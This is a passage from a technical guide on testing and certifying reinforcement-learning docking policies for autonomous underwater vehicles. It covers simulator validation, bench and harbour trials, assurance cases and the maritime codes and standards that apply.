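Lloyd's Register makes the owner responsible for writing the envelope in a document called a concept of operations. This covers the vehicle's maximum speed, depth and endurance, how it finds its position, its fallback modes and the weather limits for launch and recovery. The conditions must include a damaged or ageing vehicle. For the docking AUV, the envelope might allow currents up to 0.2 m/s, payloads up to 1 kg and one weak thruster, and require at least three metres of visibility and nobody in the water. These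 limits protect the vehicle only if the crew can check them, so the crew needs a current meter at the station and a way to measure visibility.

### Simulator, software and electronics

How closely the simulator has to match reality depends on what the team uses it for. *Assurance of simulation models* (2021), from DNV, another classification society, uses the risk of the application to set how much confidence the team needs in the model. The team then checks whether the model's supplier works to that standard, whether the concept behind the model is suitable, whether the program implements the concept correctly and whether the results match reality. In a later presentation, DNV tied the required confidence to the risk that the model "is fooling the user".

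An AUV team needs little confidence in a simulator used only to train the docking policy, because later tests can expose its errors. The team needs much more if the simulator replaces tank tests in strong currents, because its predictions may next be tested in the harbour. Many underwater simulators come from small research groups, so the team may have to do checks that would otherwise fall to the supplier.

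Software tests should begin by feeding the same recorded sensor readings to the policy on the training computer and on the vehicle. The commands should agree except for rounding. This comparison catches swapped axes, thrusters in the wrong order and mistaken units. For example, if the policy learned with angles in radians and the vehicle supplies degrees, a heading error of 10 degrees enters the policy as 10 radians, which is more than one and a half full turns.

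Engineers can use mathematical proof to check some of the software around the policy. In Yan and colleagues' method, an engineer writes a requirement in restricted English, and a program translates it into a formal statement for one of three checking tools. The tool's result becomes evidence in the assurance case. This method suits software with a few explicit modes, such as the Last Response Engine, but it does not show that a neural network steers well.

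A hardware-in-the-loop test, like CougUV's, connects the vehicle's real electronics to a simulator and is especially good at exposing timing problems. Suppose the docking policy sends a command every 0.2 seconds, but processing each camera image takes 0.25 seconds once the computer is hot. At 0.3 m/s, the vehicle has moved 7.5 cm by the time the image is ready. If the station's funnels accept an error of 25 cm, the delay uses up 30% of that margin.

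Several of Lloyd's Register's requirements can be tested on the bench. The control system has to recover automatically and safely after a power failure. After a serious malfunction, the vehicle has to enter a safe state and then help the crew find it. The team can cut the power for two seconds during an approach, unplug the camera or fill the memory card, and repeat each fault a hundred times without putting the vehicle in the water. A computer that restarts and continues with its last forward command would fail the test. Bench tests cannot reproduce a leak, a connector that loosens under pressure or weed around a propeller.

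### Real vehicles with virtual obstacles

Tank tests check whether the bench results hold in water. The vehicle needs to dock with a foam copy of the station first, while an outside camera independently measures its position. The team can then move to open water while keeping the obstacles virtual.

The Marseille harbour trials of a BlueROV2 Heavy in *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* used a 3D model that the team had built from photographs of the site. The policy received 84 numbers describing the goal, the virtual obstacles and the edges of the work area. At each step it chose one of seven heading changes, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right.

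Before the sea trials, the team compared the policy with the dynamic window approach, a conventional planner that scores possible movements and chooses the best. Each made 100 simulated runs among ten obstacles.

| Outcome in simulation | Learned policy | Conventional planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 55 | 8 |
| Hit an obstacle | 17 | 76 |
| Left the permitted area | 28 | 16 |

The policy did much better than the planner, but the planner failed 92 times out of 100 and may have been badly tuned. The policy itself failed in 45 runs, too many to justify a trial among real obstacles. In a harbour, a vehicle that leaves the permitted area could hit a quay.

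During training, the policy had reached the goal in about 73% of runs on average. The team attributes the drop to 55% partly to the small number of test runs, but a policy with a true success rate of 70% would do this badly in only about one in a thousand such tests. The team's other explanation, that the test layouts were harder, is more plausible and implies that the success rate depends heavily on where the obstacles are.

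In the harbour, the real vehicle followed paths broadly similar to those in simulation. The trials show that the whole chain from positioning to thrusters works, but the team doesn't report the number of runs, collisions or distances, so it is unclear how often the vehicle avoids obstacles. The acoustic positioning was accurate only to within a metre, so a recorded near miss with a virtual obstacle could have been a collision. The team suggests improving the positioning by matching live camera images to the photographs used to build the 3D model. Virtual obstacles also cast no sonar shadow and create no eddies in the current, so the vehicle still needs a later test with real ones.

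### Sheltered water and supervised missions

In sheltered water, a recovery line keeps the vehicle from getting lost, but its drag changes how the vehicle moves. A team can use the line for the first runs, then replace it with an escort boat that tracks the vehicle by sound.

An instrumented range makes these trials more informative. Marine Technology News' *UK Subsea Trials Site Completes First Major Test* (2026) describes one at Smart Sound Plymouth, where a £1.2 million project has added acoustic positioning and communication equipment to the seabed. In a demonstration there, two AUVs navigated at the same time using only this equipment. An uncrewed boat tracked and controlled one AUV and collected data from an instrument that measures currents.

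Measurements of the water current can help a team pair harbour runs with simulated copies, although the current at the instrument may differ from the current at the vehicle. If the vehicle will later work without the seabed devices, the team should use them to score the trial, not to steer the vehicle. The Plymouth demonstration did not test learned control.

On the first supervised missions, the policy can run in the background while a conventional controller steers, and the crew then compares the two sets of commands. This reveals wild commands safely, but it cannot show how the policy's mistakes would build up, so the policy eventually has to steer.

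Lloyd's Register requires a way to override an autonomous system quickly enough for the type of operation. Because acoustic messages are delayed, a supervisor can help end a mission that is going wrong, but the vehicle must still avoid the station by itself in the last metre. Monitoring Autosub3 over a distance before each mission was a similar precaution.

After release, the evidence starts to go out of date. DNV recommends continuous monitoring and regular updates to the evidence for systems that use AI, because models, data and operating conditions change. Lloyd's Register requires a process for managing changes to the control system. For the docking AUV, a simple version would be:

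| Change | Where the team starts again |
|---|---|
| Payload within the tested range | Weigh and balance the vehicle, then a short tank test |
| Payload outside the tested range | Operating envelope |
| Retrained policy | Software tests |
| New camera or position sensor | Simulator validation |
| Update to the vehicle's operating system | Software tests, then hardware in the loop |
| Different harbour | Hazard analysis |

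### The assurance case for an AUV in *ACCESS*

An assurance case organises the logs, plots and test reports from these steps into an argument that someone outside the team can check. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom. Notes record the assumptions and the context in which each claim holds.

The case for the AUV in *ACCESS* has four supporting parts: the hardware, the operator, the Last Response Engine and the autopilot. One claim is that whenever the engine senses a fixed obstacle nearby, it commands the autopilot to slow to 0.1 m/s. This claim assumes that the operator is not in control and depends on other claims about the sensors and the autopilot.

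| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The engine switches to High Caution when a collision is possible | The design model contains the necessary transitions |
| It then orders a speed of 0.1 m/s | The design model contains this order |
| It cannot deadlock | A computer-checked proof about the model |
| It accepts no navigation commands from the operator | None yet |
| The real software behaves like the model | None yet |
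| The modelling language suits the task | None yet |

An inspector can immediately see that nothing yet links this evidence to the software on the vehicle, a gap that would be easy to miss in a folder of successful proofs.

The evidence can contain mistakes. The first claim relies on a short program that looks for three transitions in the model. According to the text, they are numbered 4, 5 and 6, but the printed program looks up 4, 6 and 7. This is probably a slip in the example, but it could make an automatic check pass or fail for the wrong reason.

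Automation helps most when the design changes. If an engineer deletes a necessary transition, the tool marks the affected claim as unsupported. In a comparison, one engineer took 505 minutes to develop and argue the case for a power supply by hand, a second took 262 minutes with general modelling tools, and a third took 87 minutes with the specialised tool. Only one engineer used each method, so some of the difference may be due to the engineers themselves. The manual figure also leaves out the steps that prepare the case for use while the vehicle is running, which makes the tool's advantage look smaller than it was.

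### A short case for the docking policy

The docking team's main claim could be that, within the operating envelope, the AUV can use this station without injuring anyone or damaging the station. The team would argue that the policy usually docks cleanly and that safeguards make the remaining failures harmless. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
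| No contact can damage the station | A speed limit of 0.2 m/s, and bench tests in which the station withstood 5 joules | The limit applies to speed through the water, and a current adds to it |
| Hard contacts are rare | 59 tank dockings without one | All were in still water |
| The vehicle backs away if it loses the marker | 500 bench tests and 20 in the tank | The tests switched the camera off, while murky water gives faint, misleading images |
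| Nobody is in the water | The harbour office closes the area, and a lookout watches it | People may ignore the closure |
| The vehicle carries the policy that the team tested | A check of the file at every start | Settings outside the file could change |

The second claim is not enough on its own. Even in still water, 59 successes only show that the rate of hard contacts is probably below 5%, so a vehicle that docks daily could still have one a month. The argument therefore depends on the first claim, that even a hard contact does no damage.

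A following current of 0.2 m/s weakens that claim, because the vehicle could then reach the station at 0.4 m/s. If its added mass is 20 kg, its kinetic energy would be ½ × 60 × 0.4², or 4.8 joules, almost the 5 joules that the station withstood. The team can strengthen the station, slow the vehicle or lower the current limit. A limit of 0.1 m/s would reduce the energy to 2.7 joules.

If evidence for murky water is lacking, the team could run more tests or set a stricter visibility limit. It can treat every other gap the same way, by gathering more evidence or narrowing its claim about the conditions the vehicle can handle. The team might first get approval only for clear water near slack tide, then widen it as evidence arrives.

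The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides templates for the part of a safety case that covers a learned component, from its safety requirements to its deployment. The method fits best when a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own training data, so the team has to replace evidence about a data set with evidence about the simulator, the reward and the range of training conditions.

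### Which rules and guides apply?

The best-known new rules for autonomous vessels do not cover AUVs. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, announced a safety code for autonomous ships in *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), but it applies only to cargo ships. The UK has rules for small uncrewed craft in Annex 2 of its Workboat Code, and in 2025 Lloyd's Register became the first organisation approved to certify vessels under that annex. For validating models, the American Bureau of Shipping's (ABS) *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024) cover similar ground to DNV's practice. DNV also published guides in 2023 for AI, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, and for digital twins.

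| Document | Does it cover AUVs? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's standard on risk and reliability | Yes, but not gliders, batteries or electric motors | Voluntary, published in February 2026 |
| Lloyd's Register's code | Yes, but not ROVs on a cable to a ship | Basis for a certificate, preliminary release of 2017 |
| DNV's practices on simulation models, AI and digital twins | Yes, where an AUV project uses them | Recommended practice |
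| ABS's notes on validating models | Yes, where an AUV project uses simulation | Guidance |
| AMLAS | Yes, for learned components | Guidance |
| UK Workboat Code, Annex 2 | Doubtful, because it concerns remotely operated vessels | National rules |
| IMO's code for autonomous ships | No | Voluntary since 1 July 2026, with a binding version due in force in 2032 |

None of the documents that clearly cover AUVs is binding by itself. An owner has to follow them only if a contract, an insurer or a national authority requires it.

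ISO's standard is the most specific to AUVs, with clauses on virtual testing, the largest permissible uncertainties, recovery and safety cases. Its introduction describes current practice as trial and error by experts, who usually judge reliability qualitatively. At 22 pages, the standard can only outline the methods, and no clause heading mentions learned controllers.

Lloyd's Register's code excludes tethered vehicles, so a research team's BlueROV2 is outside the code when controlled through a cable from a ship but inside it when running on its own computer without the cable. The code also requires a surfaced AUV to show lights and shapes and make sound signals so that ships can avoid it, a requirement that a reliable underwater docking policy does not help meet.

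### Who decides?

The owner makes the main decision about deployment. Under Lloyd's Register's code, the owner defines what the vehicle is for, and an independent party verifies that the vehicle meets the code. Autosub3's owner made the final decision after experts had estimated the risk of losing the vehicle.

An insurer can influence the decision to deploy by refusing cover, raising the premium or making the owner bear part of any loss. Its interest is mainly financial, so it may accept a risk to marine life or to a scientific programme that others would not.

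A classification society can certify that a vehicle meets a code, but certification is not approval for a particular mission. If the owner sends the vehicle outside its stated operating limits, the certificate is no longer a good guide to the risk.

The flag state, the country where a ship is registered, has a clear role for ships but often a less clear one for a small AUV launched from a quay. In the docking example, the harbour authority would probably matter more because it can close the area or refuse permission. A coastal state can also restrict research in its waters.

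Navies can set their own requirements for their vehicles. *Pioneering goal-based assurance for uncrewed assets* (Lloyd's Register, 2023) describes how RNMB *Hydra*, an 11-metre uncrewed mine-hunting boat, received a certificate under Lloyd's Register's naval code and was also being assessed under its code for unmanned systems. Lloyd's Register says traditional detailed rules do not always suit such craft, so it uses goals that designers can meet in different ways. This leaves more room for new technology, but also for disagreement about whether the evidence is good enough.

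Whoever decides whether to deploy a vehicle should not rely only on the people who trained its policy. *ACCESS* recommends that one team build the model of a system's behaviour and another verify it. A small research group can at least ask another group to choose the test conditions and keep them secret until the day of the test.

### Do the tests use up the time that simulation saved?

One objection is that simulation only moves field time from training to testing. If the docking team spends 10 hours on tank dockings, 20 hours in sheltered water and 40 hours on supervised missions, the tests would take 70 hours, longer than the training that simulation replaced. By the earlier estimate for Chaffre and colleagues' policy, training a simple policy directly in a tank would take about 46 hours, including restarts.

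However, a policy trained in the tank would need the same tests, so the fair comparison is 70 hours with simulation against 116 without. Simulation saves about 40% of the hours here, and more for tasks that take longer to learn. The hours it removes are also the most dangerous ones, when the policy is least trained. Some of the testing can also be done during useful work. For instance, a conventional controller can carry out a harbour inspection, with the policy taking over only for the docking at the end.

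The objection is stronger when the alternative is a conventional controller. An engineer might tune a PID controller in an afternoon, and it may need fewer tests because its behaviour is easier to predict. Simulation saves no field time in that case, and the extra testing is justified only if the learned policy can do something the PID controller cannot.

Frequent retraining increases the time spent on testing. If every retrained policy needs another 30 hours in the tank and sheltered water, five changes of payload require 150 hours of testing, however quickly the training runs. A team can avoid most of this testing by training one policy for the whole range of payloads and testing it at the extremes. A team with several vehicles of the same type can also spread the cost of the simulator, bench equipment and test range across them.
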